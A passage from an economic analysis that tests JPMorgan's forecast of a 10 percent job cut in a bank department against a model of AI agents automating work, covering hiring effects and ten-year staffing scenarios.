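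We can also run the formula backward to test a published forecast. JPMorgan expects a 10 percent cut in five years. For this department to shrink that much, with the other values at their central estimates, agents would have to be able to take on about 71 percent of its work if volume grew at 3 percent, or 32 percent if volume did not grow. JPMorgan called its forecast conservative, which is reasonable if the bank expects volume to grow slowly or is counting savings from ordinary software and from moving work elsewhere. The forecast would be quite ambitious if agents had to produce the whole cut while volume grew at 3 percent.

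In the central case, the department ends up slightly larger than it began, so nobody outside the bank would see a job cut. Agents would instead reduce hiring. Without them, the department would grow to 1,159 people. Assuming 10 percent of the staff leave each year, the bank would hire about 690 people over the five years without agents and about 520 with them, a quarter fewer.

If every convertible task is converted and nothing else changes, the department grows to about 1,110 staff over ten years, because the savings stop after year seven while volume keeps growing. Holding staff at 1,000 would require the automated share to rise from 40 to 58 percent. That is plausible given how fast the models are improving, but Roessner's forecast for 2000 went wrong by relying on a similar assumption, that savings would speed up in the second decade.
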